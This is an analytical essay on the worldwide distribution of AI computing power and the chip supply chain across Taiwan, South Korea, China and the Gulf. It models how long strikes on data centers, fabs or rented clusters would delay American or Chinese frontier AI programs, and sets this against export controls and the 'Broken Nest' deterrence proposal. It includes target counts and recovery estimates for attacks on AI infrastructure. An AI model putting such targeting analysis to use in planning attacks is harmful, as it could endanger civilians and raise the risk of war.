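If the United States has 72 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 10 percent, all other countries have 18 percent, or about 9 million H100 equivalents delivered to Europe, the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Japan and elsewhere. American companies own or rent only part of this, and no published figure covers the Gulf alone.

In May 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and expected the first 200 megawatts to start running in 2026. If that first part had as much computing power per megawatt as the largest American campuses, it would hold about 220,000 H100 equivalents, less than 1 percent of the number operating in the United States. The United States currently receives that many in less than three days.

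Iran's strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in 2026 showed that an attacker can hit American-owned data centers without attacking American territory. But the Gulf doesn't yet have enough computing power for such strikes to delay a frontier program much. In an April 2026 article for Epoch AI, Josh You concluded that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI computing, though it could slow the construction of data centers and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The region may therefore matter more to American companies for its money and electricity than for the chips it already has.

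### Where new chips come from

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced processors range from 62 to 92 percent. The lower figure comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which used production capacity in 2024. The higher one appears in Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, which relied on a 2021 industry study of chips made with processes below 10 nanometers. (A process's size in nanometers is now mostly a label, with smaller numbers for newer technology.)

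The higher figure is more informative for AI chips. Total capacity includes Intel's fabs in the United States and Samsung's in South Korea, but Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all rely on TSMC for their main AI processors. Scher and colleagues' estimate of around 90 percent for TSMC is also specific to AI chips.

Packaging is also concentrated in Taiwan, although there is no comparable public figure for its share. HBM comes mainly from South Korea. SK Hynix and Samsung together supplied roughly four-fifths of it, according to industry estimates from 2025. The third producer, Micron, is American but makes its HBM mostly in Taiwan and Japan.

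| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Most of the world's supply, from TSMC | Samsung, with few large AI customers | Very few; the new firm Rapidus plans to start advanced production in 2027 | One TSMC fab; Intel makes mainly its own processors |
| Advanced packaging | Most TSMC and ASE lines | Some Amkor and Samsung lines | Little | Intel lines; TSMC and Amkor plants under construction |
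| HBM | Part of Micron's output | SK Hynix and Samsung | Part of Micron's output | Very little; Micron and SK Hynix plan to expand |

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is the biggest attempt to change this. Its first fab has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, with about the same yields as in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. The company finished the second fab's building in 2025. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC would start moving machines into the second fab in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027.

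TSMC is targeting the second half of 2027 for volume production at its second Arizona fab and the end of the decade for its third, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It broke ground on the fifth on December 4, 2026, without announcing when it would open. The company plans to spend $265 billion on 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), but at the end of 2026 only one of the 12 is making chips. TSMC also keeps expanding in Taiwan. TrendForce reported that it would begin equipping two more advanced plants there in the third quarter of 2026.

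Even one fab could supply many AI chips in an emergency. TSMC describes the Arizona site as producing tens of thousands of wafers a month. If the working fab made 20,000 and TSMC devoted them all to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the fab could make enough processors for 500,000 chips a month. This assumes that each chip needs two large processors and that 50 of the roughly 60 that fit on a wafer work. At about 2.3 H100 equivalents each, the chips would provide around 30 percent of the computing power now delivered worldwide. TSMC would have to stop making chips there for its other customers, including Apple, which expects more than 100 million from the fab in 2026.

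But Nvidia couldn't use these processors without packaging, and TSMC began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. When Nvidia showed the first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, the processors still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Intel packages chips in the United States, but a chip designed for TSMC's packaging method would need changes first. The Arizona fab therefore protects the United States much less against the loss of Taiwan than its output suggests.

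### A nuclear power or its suppliers

An attacker would have to hit between 15 and roughly 100 campuses on the territory of a nuclear-armed state to destroy half of the American stock. American governments have deliberately left open how they would respond to a large conventional attack at home. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States might use nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances, which could include non-nuclear attacks on civilian infrastructure. The 2022 review was more restrictive but still gave nuclear weapons a role in deterring a narrow range of non-nuclear attacks with strategic consequences. An American government might well see the destruction of a large part of its AI industry in one day as such an attack.

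Attacking the plants that supply the United States would avoid American territory but could still involve the American military. The United States has mutual defense treaties with South Korea and Japan and keeps tens of thousands of troops in each country. Its 2018 review also covered attacks on the infrastructure of allies and partners. An attack on South Korea's memory plants would therefore carry a high risk of war with the United States.

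The American commitment to Taiwan is weaker than the one to South Korea. A 1979 law requires the United States to maintain the capacity to resist force against Taiwan but does not commit it to fight. Bloomberg Economics notes that President Trump suggested during his 2024 campaign that Taiwan should pay for its defense and has since avoided an explicit commitment. China also regards the island as part of its territory. It might therefore see an attack on Taiwan's plants as less likely to bring the United States into a war than an attack on South Korea's. But American companies would lose nearly their whole supply of AI processors, which would give Washington a stronger reason to intervene.

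The legal case for attacking a supplier's country is weak. The United Nations Charter permits force in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's approval, and selling memory chips is not an armed attack. The law of neutrality doesn't help the attacker either, because the Fifth Hague Convention of 1907 does not require a neutral state to stop private companies from exporting even weapons to a country at war. SK Hynix's sales of HBM to Nvidia would not make South Korea a party to a conflict.

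A state could also interrupt the flow of chips without deliberately damaging a plant. Bloomberg Economics considers a full blockade of Taiwan very costly and unlikely, but expects it would exhaust the world's chip inventories within weeks. If the fabs had to stop for lack of supplies, exports could take months to resume after the blockade ended. In an invasion, the fabs might stop even if both sides wanted to preserve them. They could lose power and communications, engineers might refuse to work, and fighting nearby could damage the buildings.

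TSMC has customers in almost every large economy, so any of these events would hurt far more people than those involved in American AI. Bloomberg Economics estimates that Apple could lose more than 90 percent of its iPhone sales and that world smartphone sales could fall by as much as 80 percent. Taiwan also makes about 18 percent of the chips that carmakers use worldwide.

China would suffer as well, because its factories put Taiwanese chips into electronics for the whole world. In an October 2026 report for Epoch AI, Daniel Carey estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would reduce China's GDP by 8.9 percent and America's by 3.2 percent in the first year, which is almost the same ratio. In a war, the losses would be closer, at 11 percent for China and 6.6 percent for the United States,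 partly because China would keep its own chips for its own factories.

### The cost to the world economy

Many published estimates give the cost of a war over Taiwan rather than the cost of losing its chip plants alone, so they also include the effects of sanctions and the damage to shipping, financial markets and Taiwan's economy.

| Source | Event | Estimated loss | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
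| Rhodium Group, 2022 | Blockade | $1.6 trillion from lost chips; more than $2 trillion in all | Yearly revenue, trade and other activity at risk |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | $2.7 trillion | World output, down 2.8 percent in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | About $5.9 trillion | World GDP, down 5.3 percent in the first year |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War between the United States and China | $10.6 trillion | World GDP, down 9.6 percent in the first year |

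Rhodium Group's estimate of $1.6 trillion comes closest to measuring the loss from the fabs alone. Its researchers took the revenue of industries that rely on TSMC and assumed that the share at risk equaled the share of chips from TSMC. They left out the effects on companies further down the chain, such as online retailers and delivery firms, which they thought would add trillions more. But revenue exceeds GDP because it includes the cost of supplies, so the figure could overstate or understate lost output.

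The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that a blockade of Taiwan would cost China and Taiwan $1.6 trillion, more than half of the total loss. It estimates that a full-scale conflict would cost $10 trillion, close to Bloomberg's figure.

Bloomberg estimates that a blockade would cost $5.9 trillion, mostly because of chips and partly because of trade tensions, so the figure is a high estimate for losing Taiwan's chip output for a year. A wider war would add about $4.7 trillion, and chips would still account for much of the damage. Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* divides the 23 percent loss forecast for South Korea into 15.5 points from semiconductors, 6 from trade and 1.5 from finance, so chips would cause about two-thirds of it.

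Both of Bloomberg's scenarios cut off more chips than an attack on AI production would. A blockade also stops Taiwan's older fabs, which reduces the world's supply of less advanced chips by 31 percent. In the war scenario, China stops exporting such chips as well. If an attacker damaged only the most advanced fabs, carmakers and appliance makers could still get most of the chips they need. Industries other than AI would lose even less if only HBM or packaging stopped, because AI uses almost all of both.

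But the damage could last much longer than Bloomberg assumes. Its scenarios cover one year, and intact fabs could start to recover once a blockade ended, whereas destroyed fabs would probably take one to four years to replace. Given both differences, destroying the advanced fabs could easily cost the world several trillion dollars.

Losing half of America's AI data centers would probably cost less. Rebuilding them at the price Nvidia's chief executive gave for a one-gigawatt site would cost about $600 billion, roughly a tenth of Bloomberg's blockade figure. The $600 billion excludes lost business, outages of ordinary cloud services in the same buildings, the war such an attack might start, and any fall in the stock market, which now depends heavily on AI companies.

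### "Broken Nest" and the fabs as a deterrent

Taiwan's chip plants may protect the island if losing them would badly hurt China, an effect many people call the silicon shield. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), an article in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan and the United States explicitly threaten to destroy the plants if China invades. It argued that American promises to defeat an invasion were losing credibility because China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. The threat was meant to convince China that even a successful invasion would leave it worse off.

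The most famous part of McKinney and Harris's plan was for Taiwan to threaten to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The United States and its allies would prepare to evacuate the engineers and would stop selling chips to China. In a more severe version, Taiwan would also threaten chip plants on the mainland. McKinney and Harris argued that Chinese industry could not manage without TSMC, because China made only 6 percent of the chips it used in 2020, and that an economic crisis would endanger the Communist Party's hold on power. They cited Sweden's threat during the Second World War to wreck the iron ore mines that Germany wanted.

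McKinney and Harris knew that China might not believe the threat, because destroying TSMC after a successful invasion would ruin Taiwan's economy without saving the island. So they suggested a mechanism that would destroy TSMC's plants automatically once an invasion was confirmed. They also wanted the United States to reassure China that it would not support Taiwanese independence, so that China would see less to lose in leaving the island alone.

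Taiwanese leaders rejected the idea of destroying TSMC's plants if Taiwan were invaded. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would make the plants inoperable anyway, because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers. That October, Chen Ming-tong, the head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said that for the same reason nobody needed to blow them up. In May 2023, after an American congressman brought up the threat again, Defense Minister Chiu Kuo-cheng said Taiwan's armed forces would not tolerate anyone destroying the island's facilities.

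The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* develops the same argument. A captured fab would still need machines, parts and servicing from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which Washington could forbid them to provide. The article adds that the proposal helps Chinese propagandists, who present it as an American plan to destroy Taiwan, and could weaken Taiwan's will to resist. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* notes that Taiwan would need advanced chips to make missiles during a war, and recommends a chip embargo against China instead.

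Military analysts doubted that the threat would deter China. In *Broken Nest*, a podcast about the article, Cliff (2022) describes a reply by Eric Chan of the US Air Force, who thought that losing the Taiwanese and Chinese chip industries would add little to the enormous economic cost of any war over Taiwan. Cliff largely agreed, noting that China's exports to the United States and Japan alone were worth more than $600 billion a year. He also argued that unification has mostly symbolic value for China's leaders, so outsiders cannot calculate how much loss they would accept to achieve it. He still thought that anything that added to China's losses from an invasion could help a little.

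The argument that China could not run captured fabs is convincing, and it weakens the case for threatening to destroy them. If an invasion would stop the plants whatever Taiwan did, China already has to expect that loss. Blowing them up would mainly make the loss permanent, so Taiwan could not recover if China later withdrew.

The threat is even less useful against a state that wants to stop American AI. McKinney and Harris wanted to deter an invasion by a country that needed TSMC's chips. If Chinese leaders attacked because they feared American superintelligence, the loss of TSMC's most advanced fabs would be part of what they wanted, and an automatic mechanism would help them achieve it. *Broken Nest* came out a year before the United States introduced broad controls on China's purchases of advanced AI chips. Lawfare has since argued that such controls may weaken the silicon shield because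 they leave China with less access to lose. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum post, predicts that a war would deprive everyone of Taiwan's chips but disrupt China's own production much less.

The main remaining deterrents to an attack on the fabs are the loss of chips for phones, computers and cars, and the damage from the war itself. These could be enough in ordinary times, given how exposed China's factories are. But a government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance might accept even a 10 percent fall in GDP to prevent it.

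New plants in Arizona could also change how well the shield protects Taiwan. Under a trade agreement signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* suggests that closer business ties could make the United States more committed to Taiwan. But if the United States could eventually make more chips at home, it would lose less from an attack on Taiwan. With only one Arizona fab in production, that is still some years away.

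### How long each loss would delay American AI

In the model, the United States would take 5.3 months to recover from losing half its AI chips. It would be 2.9 months behind where it would have been without the loss after one year, and 1.1 months behind after two. If American companies could also buy all the new chips that now go to other countries except China, recovery would take about 4.4 months.

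Buildings and electricity could take longer to replace than the chips, because an attack that destroyed dozens of campuses would create enormous demand for transformers, cooling equipment and construction workers. If replacement halls weren't ready for a year, the recovery would also take a year.

The delay from losing Taiwan depends on how much of the supply it provides and how long its output is missing. The table covers losses of 62 percent of the supply (Bloomberg's figure for Taiwan's share), 90 percent (Scher and colleagues' figure) and 100 percent. It assumes that output elsewhere keeps growing at its previous pace and that production in Taiwan later resumes at its previous level.

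| Months without Taiwan's output | Lag if Taiwan provides 62 percent | Lag if Taiwan provides 90 percent | Lag if Taiwan provides everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 24 | 10 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| 48 | 12 months | 27 months | 48 months |

The middle column is probably the most realistic for a short stoppage. If Taiwan's packaging lines stop too, the right-hand column may be closer at first, because chips being packaged would also be lost and fewer would be delivered after the attack than if only the fabs had stopped.

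Suppose that no AI chips arrive for 12 months while companies build new packaging lines, and that the Arizona fab then supplies 30 percent of the old flow, growing at the usual rate, until Taiwan's production resumes a year later. The final lag would be about 19 months instead of 24, provided that other customers gave up the fab's entire output and companies could get enough HBM. This probably overstates the time saved, because the surviving plants would need machines and materials from the same suppliers that Taiwan was using to rebuild.

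A blockade that left the plants intact would cause a much shorter delay. If it lasted three months and the plants needed another three to resume shipments, the United States would fall at most six months behind. An attacker trying to stop a program a year from its goal would need to keep the blockade going much longer, while its own economy also suffered.

If Taiwan provides 90 percent of the supply, then about six months after losing that supply, the United States would have fewer chips than if it had lost half its stock. If Taiwan provides 62 percent, this takes about eight months. The two dates are close because deliveries grow so fast that the chips lost to even a partial cut in production soon outnumber those in half the country's data centers.

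For a single program with government support, both delays could be much shorter. If OpenAI's chips are all in the United States, it uses about 14 to 21 percent of the American stock. If an attack destroyed half of that stock, OpenAI could take over enough of the surviving chips from other users to carry on. If it lost its supply of new chips instead, it could take over existing ones to keep doubling its computing power every nine months for 20 to 26 months, or to quadruple it every year for 14 to 17 months. By the end of that time, other American companies, including competitors such as Anthropic and Google, would have to give up almost all of their AI computing power.

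## The Chinese program: domestic chips, imported chips and rented computing power

Chinese companies get their computing power from more varied sources than American companies do. They use chips from Chinese plants, chips they bought legally from Nvidia and AMD, smuggled chips, and chips in other countries that they rent over the internet. An attack on data centers or chip plants in China would therefore miss a large part of the computing power a Chinese program can use.

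### How much computing power China has

In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zakaria estimated that the chips from all four sources were together equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Source | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports and shipment estimates |
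| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Suppliers' sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Simulation based on known cases |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centers |

The simulations draw a random value for each uncertain quantity, many thousands of times, and record the spread of the totals, but they can't correct for bad assumptions. When American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, Zakaria's median estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

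*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a companion article by Corvino, estimates how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrives at the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. Corvino and Zakaria compared numbers only after finishing, though Corvino admits that their errors might happen to match. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that gave a figure of 1.59 million petaflops for the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). If that figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million H100s, close to Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips on Chinese soil.

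Estimates vary most for smuggled and rented chips. *Diversion and resale* (Juniewicz, 2026) combines evidence on chips leaving legitimate supply chains with evidence on sellers inside China. Its median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Publicly alleged cases alone total nearly 300,000. For rented chips, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives bounds of 670,000 and 9 million. The upper bound is so high because American cloud companies own most of the world's AI chips and don't publish how many serve Chinese customers.

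These totals leave out most of 2026. Chinese designers will probably add about 1.1 million H100 equivalents this year, and legal and smuggled imports perhaps another 100,000 to 600,000. That would bring the stock on Chinese soil to between 3 and 3.7 million. The middle value, 3.3 million, is about 7 percent of the estimated world total and less than the 3.4 to 5 million that OpenAI alone may be using. Google had around 5 million before 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. At this pace, China's stock doubles about every 15 months, while the world's doubles every nine.

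### Companies and regions

In Zakaria's count, Huawei-designed chips provide 78 percent of the Chinese-made computing power. Alibaba's chip unit accounts for 8 percent, Cambricon for 5 percent, and seven smaller companies for the rest. Much less is publicly known about who owns the machines. The largest users are probably the big internet companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance. Washington has approved all three to buy Nvidia's H200.

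Since 2022, a state plan called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has steered new data centers toward inland provinces with cheap electricity and land. It designates eight national hubs, of which four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou and the others serve the large cities of the east coast and the Sichuan basin. The planners wanted to relieve strained eastern power grids, but the policy also spreads computing power over a wide area and puts more of it far from large populations.

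Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the western deserts, or about 3,200 per site. If all of China's chips were in data centers of that size, an attacker would have to destroy around 500 sites to eliminate half of the chips. The internet companies surely have larger data centers, so the true number is lower, but nobody seems to have published a count. The comparable American figure is between 15 and a little over 100.

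### What Chinese plants produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In computing power, Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Nvidia will ship that year. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is only 6 percent.

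Memory is the main limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in late 2024, before American export controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. Huawei has stretched the supply by making a version of the 950 that uses slower memory and is meant for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed.

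| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile and 2025 smuggling | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The first two columns come from Epoch AI, and the last multiplies them by each chip's speed. Foreign memory accounts for just over 40 percent of Huawei's computing output this year, and most of that memory came from a stockpile that Huawei can't legally refill.

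Epoch AI may be overestimating Chinese HBM production. It assumes that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a South Korean report that CXMT was still testing its HBM3 and was unlikely to reach mass production this year. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, found in late November that no Chinese maker was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own without naming the manufacturer. If there were no Chinese HBM in 2026, Huawei's output would be about 14 percent lower than Epoch AI estimates. The error would matter more in 2027, when the stockpile is gone.

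The supply of processors seems less tight. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes the processors with older machines that need several passes to form the finest patterns. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast in 2025 that SMIC's capacity for its most advanced processes would be 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000. A rough calculation gives an even lower figure. Each Ascend 950 uses two processors of about 400 square millimeters, and about 140 of these fit on a wafer. If only 20 to 40 percent of them work, the 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 3,000 to 6,000 wafers a month.

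Analysts are fairly sure that HBM limits output now. Huawei's decision to sell a chip without HBM is good evidence of this, because the company gives up a lot of performance. But Tom's Hardware argues in *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* that SMIC's capacity and yields will ultimately determine how many chips Cambricon can make, because Cambricon competes with Huawei and phone-chip makers for the same wafers. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, when the weakness of each chip will hold Huawei back more. It also calls its estimate of smuggled HBM highly speculative.

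Production is also slow. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Ascend chip. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that the processor takes eight months, compared with three at TSMC. If the fabs stopped, chips already in production could therefore keep arriving for five to eight months, and after a restart the first new chips would take about as long to arrive.

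### What foreign suppliers can sell

The United States first restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with slightly weakened versions, which the government banned a year later. Nvidia then sold the much slower H20 until April 2025. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed the policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let companies apply to export chips like the H200, which is about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. Officials then approved ten Chinese buyers.

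By then, Beijing was the bigger obstacle to H200 imports. It restricted them to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 of the chips ended up in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several internet companies did obtain around 10,000 each. On November 17, Nvidia announced that it had stopped the shipments and had no current plans to resume them.

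The chips in Hong Kong equal nearly a fifth of the stock on the mainland, or six and a half months of Chinese production. They have already left Taiwan and the United States, so the Chinese government could probably bring most of them into use simply by allowing them onto the mainland. They serve as a strategic reserve, although the government doesn't seem to have planned one.

### Plants and data centers inside a nuclear power

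China's advanced chip production depends on a few companies. SMIC makes most of the processors, although Huawei is building its own fabs. CXMT and the smaller XMC are the only HBM makers in Epoch AI's model of Huawei's supply. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that CXMT has three 12-inch wafer fabs.

Chinese plants could also take longer to restore than the one to four years estimated for a fab in Taiwan, because SMIC couldn't legally replace many of its foreign machines. Epoch AI doubts that Chinese companies will produce advanced lithography machines before 2030. Some other equipment would be easier to replace. China can still import most of the machines that align, bond and polish stacked chips, and Chinese companies have begun to make their own. But American rules restrict much of the equipment that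 deposits the metal connections between layers.

SMIC could replace lithography machines lost in a strike with machines from older lines that make chips for cars and appliances, because its advanced process uses the same general type of machine as its 28-nanometer process. TSMC would not have that option if it lost its best plants. Installing and testing the machines would take months, and the owners of the older lines would lose output, but a government that put AI first could order the move. A partial loss of SMIC's advanced capacity might not reduce the output of AI chips at all. If the SemiAnalysis figures are right, SMIC could lose two-thirds of that capacity and still supply Huawei, provided that phone makers and other customers gave up their wafers.

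The risk of nuclear escalation is not a reason to prefer striking plants over data centers, or the reverse. Almost all of these plants, like the data centers, are on the mainland, and the Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China had more than 600 nuclear warheads. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but an attacker could not be sure that the promise would hold after a large conventional attack. An attack on the plants might be smaller because there are fewer targets, but it would still be an attack on the Chinese mainland.

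The economic harm would differ from that of losing TSMC. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 91 percent of it from China (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*), so most of the direct loss would fall on Chinese customers. CXMT's revenue was more than five times as high, at $17.8 billion. It makes mainly ordinary memory, which has been in short supply since 2025, so losing it would also make computers and phones more expensive in other countries.

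### The delay with imports open and closed

Destroying Chinese plants would not stop legal imports, smuggling or renting, so the delay depends on whether China can still get foreign chips. In the first column of the table, China can buy enough for its stock to double every nine months, as the world's does. Imports would start at about 160,000 H100 equivalents a month, or roughly 8 percent of Nvidia's 2026 output, and Chinese plants would supply 36 percent of China's new chips. In the second column, no foreign chips enter China. Chinese plants add about 92,000 H100 equivalents a month to a stock of 3.3 million, which doubles in 24 months. Neither column counts rented chips.

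| | Imports open | Imports closed |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time if half of the data centers are lost | 5 months | 14 months |
| Recovery time if all data centers are lost | 9 months | 24 months |
| Lasting lag if Chinese plants stop for 12 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Lasting lag if Chinese plants stop for 24 months | 5 months | 24 months |
| Lasting lag if Chinese plants stop for 48 months | 6 months | 48 months |

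If China can still import chips, losing all its AI chip plants for four years delays its program by only six months. Even that is probably an overestimate, because the model leaves imports on their previous path, whereas Chinese companies would try to buy more. If China can't import chips, the same loss delays the program by four years.

Cutting off imports also makes data centers harder to replace. A country that depends on its own slow production needs 14 months to replace half its chips, nearly three times as long as a country that can buy freely. If an attack destroyed all the data centers and stopped the plants for 24 months, the stock of chips would take four years to recover.

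The current situation lies between the two columns. Legal imports have nearly stopped, smuggling continues, and 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing released those chips after an attack on the plants while other imports stayed closed, the lag from a 24-month stoppage would fall to about 18 months.

The calculation for closed imports assumes steady growth, but Chinese production will probably grow unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. In an optimistic scenario where China expands memory production very quickly, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030. If that happens, China could replace lost data centers much faster at the end of the decade than it can now, but losing plants would hurt it far more, and an attacker who waited until then would have more plants to strike.

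Counting chips in H100 equivalents probably overstates how much a frontier program would lose if Huawei's plants were struck. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips. Foreign chips may therefore matter more for training than a simple count implies, though Chinese chips can run finished models.

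A single program could also hold out longer than the country as a whole. If it used a fifth of the chips on the mainland and the government gave it first claim on the rest, it could keep doubling its computing power every nine months for about 21 months without any new chips. The Chinese government could probably order such a transfer more easily than the American government could.

### Rented chips and their host countries

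More than a third of the computing power in Zakaria's total is outside China. Much of it is in Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies use clusters built for them or rent from local and American operators. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, filled data centers across the region with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

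Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because sending data over long distances takes time. A reader replied that Chinese rules against moving user data abroad are a likelier obstacle. I find that more convincing, because if a training run stays within one data center, the developer only has to send the training data once and collect the finished model.

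To destroy this capacity, an attacker would have to bomb Malaysia or one of its neighbors, which are not parties to the dispute. Malaysia and Singapore have a defense arrangement with Britain, Australia and New Zealand to consult if either is attacked, and Thailand is an American ally. An American attack would also destroy machines that belong to American companies and serve many other customers. The third-country problem therefore applies to China's data centers, while for the American program it mainly concerns chip plants in Taiwan and South Korea.

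Rented computing power has a weakness that chips in China don't have, because the operator can close the customer's account. The host government can order the operator to do so, suspend its license or cut off its electricity. None of these steps requires military force, and the chips remain available to other customers.

Washington has begun to use this weakness. Guidance from May 2026 still allowed legitimate data centers to keep operating (BIS 2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since November 19, requires a license for chips anywhere in the world that will give Chinese companies a significant amount of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of chip performance, or about 760 H100s by a conversion in Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), so the rule covers even fairly small clusters. Exports of advanced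 chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license too, except for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. Morrison Foerster's legal analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), notes that data centers that continue without a license face "future export restrictions". That may do little to deter an operator that already has all the chips it wants. The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of social media companies, and inspectors may struggle to tell whether a cluster is ranking videos or training a frontier model.

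Host governments have more to lose. BIS threatens import restrictions and tighter chip limits against countries that tolerate evasion. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026) reports that shares in one Malaysian company fell by as much as 19 percent when the news came out. These risks give host governments a strong reason to cooperate, though they also want Chinese investment and may resent being told whom their companies can serve.

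If hosts and operators cut off all the rented chips, China would lose about as much computing power as its plants produce in 11 months. This loss would be easier to reverse than damage from a strike, because a host could change its mind and restore access the same day. That could be useful in a negotiation, but it would be less reassuring to a government that wants to remove the capacity permanently.

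### Export controls instead of strikes

Supporters of export controls can argue that the controls already do much of what an attack on chip production would do, without killing anyone. In the delay model, China takes 24 months to double its stock if imports are closed and nine months if they are open. Two years of closed imports therefore put China 15 months behind, which is three times the delay from an attack that puts its domestic plants out of action for 24 months while imports stay open.

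The gap between the countries is consistent with a large effect from export controls. The United States has about ten times as much computing power on its soil as China, and it had as much as China has now roughly two to two and a half years ago. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls, which reduce the number of chips it can make by limiting HBM and weaken each chip by keeping SMIC from the best lithography machines. It expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. But export controls don't explain the whole gap. American companies also spend far more on data centers, and Beijing has turned away H200s that Washington was willing to let China buy.

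China gets around the controls on a large scale. Smuggled and rented chips together make up just over half of Zakaria's total for China. Renting was generally legal until the November rule, so it reflects a gap in the controls more than weak enforcement. But smuggling alone may have brought in as many chips as legal sales. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Huawei also obtained about $500 million worth of advanced wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo.

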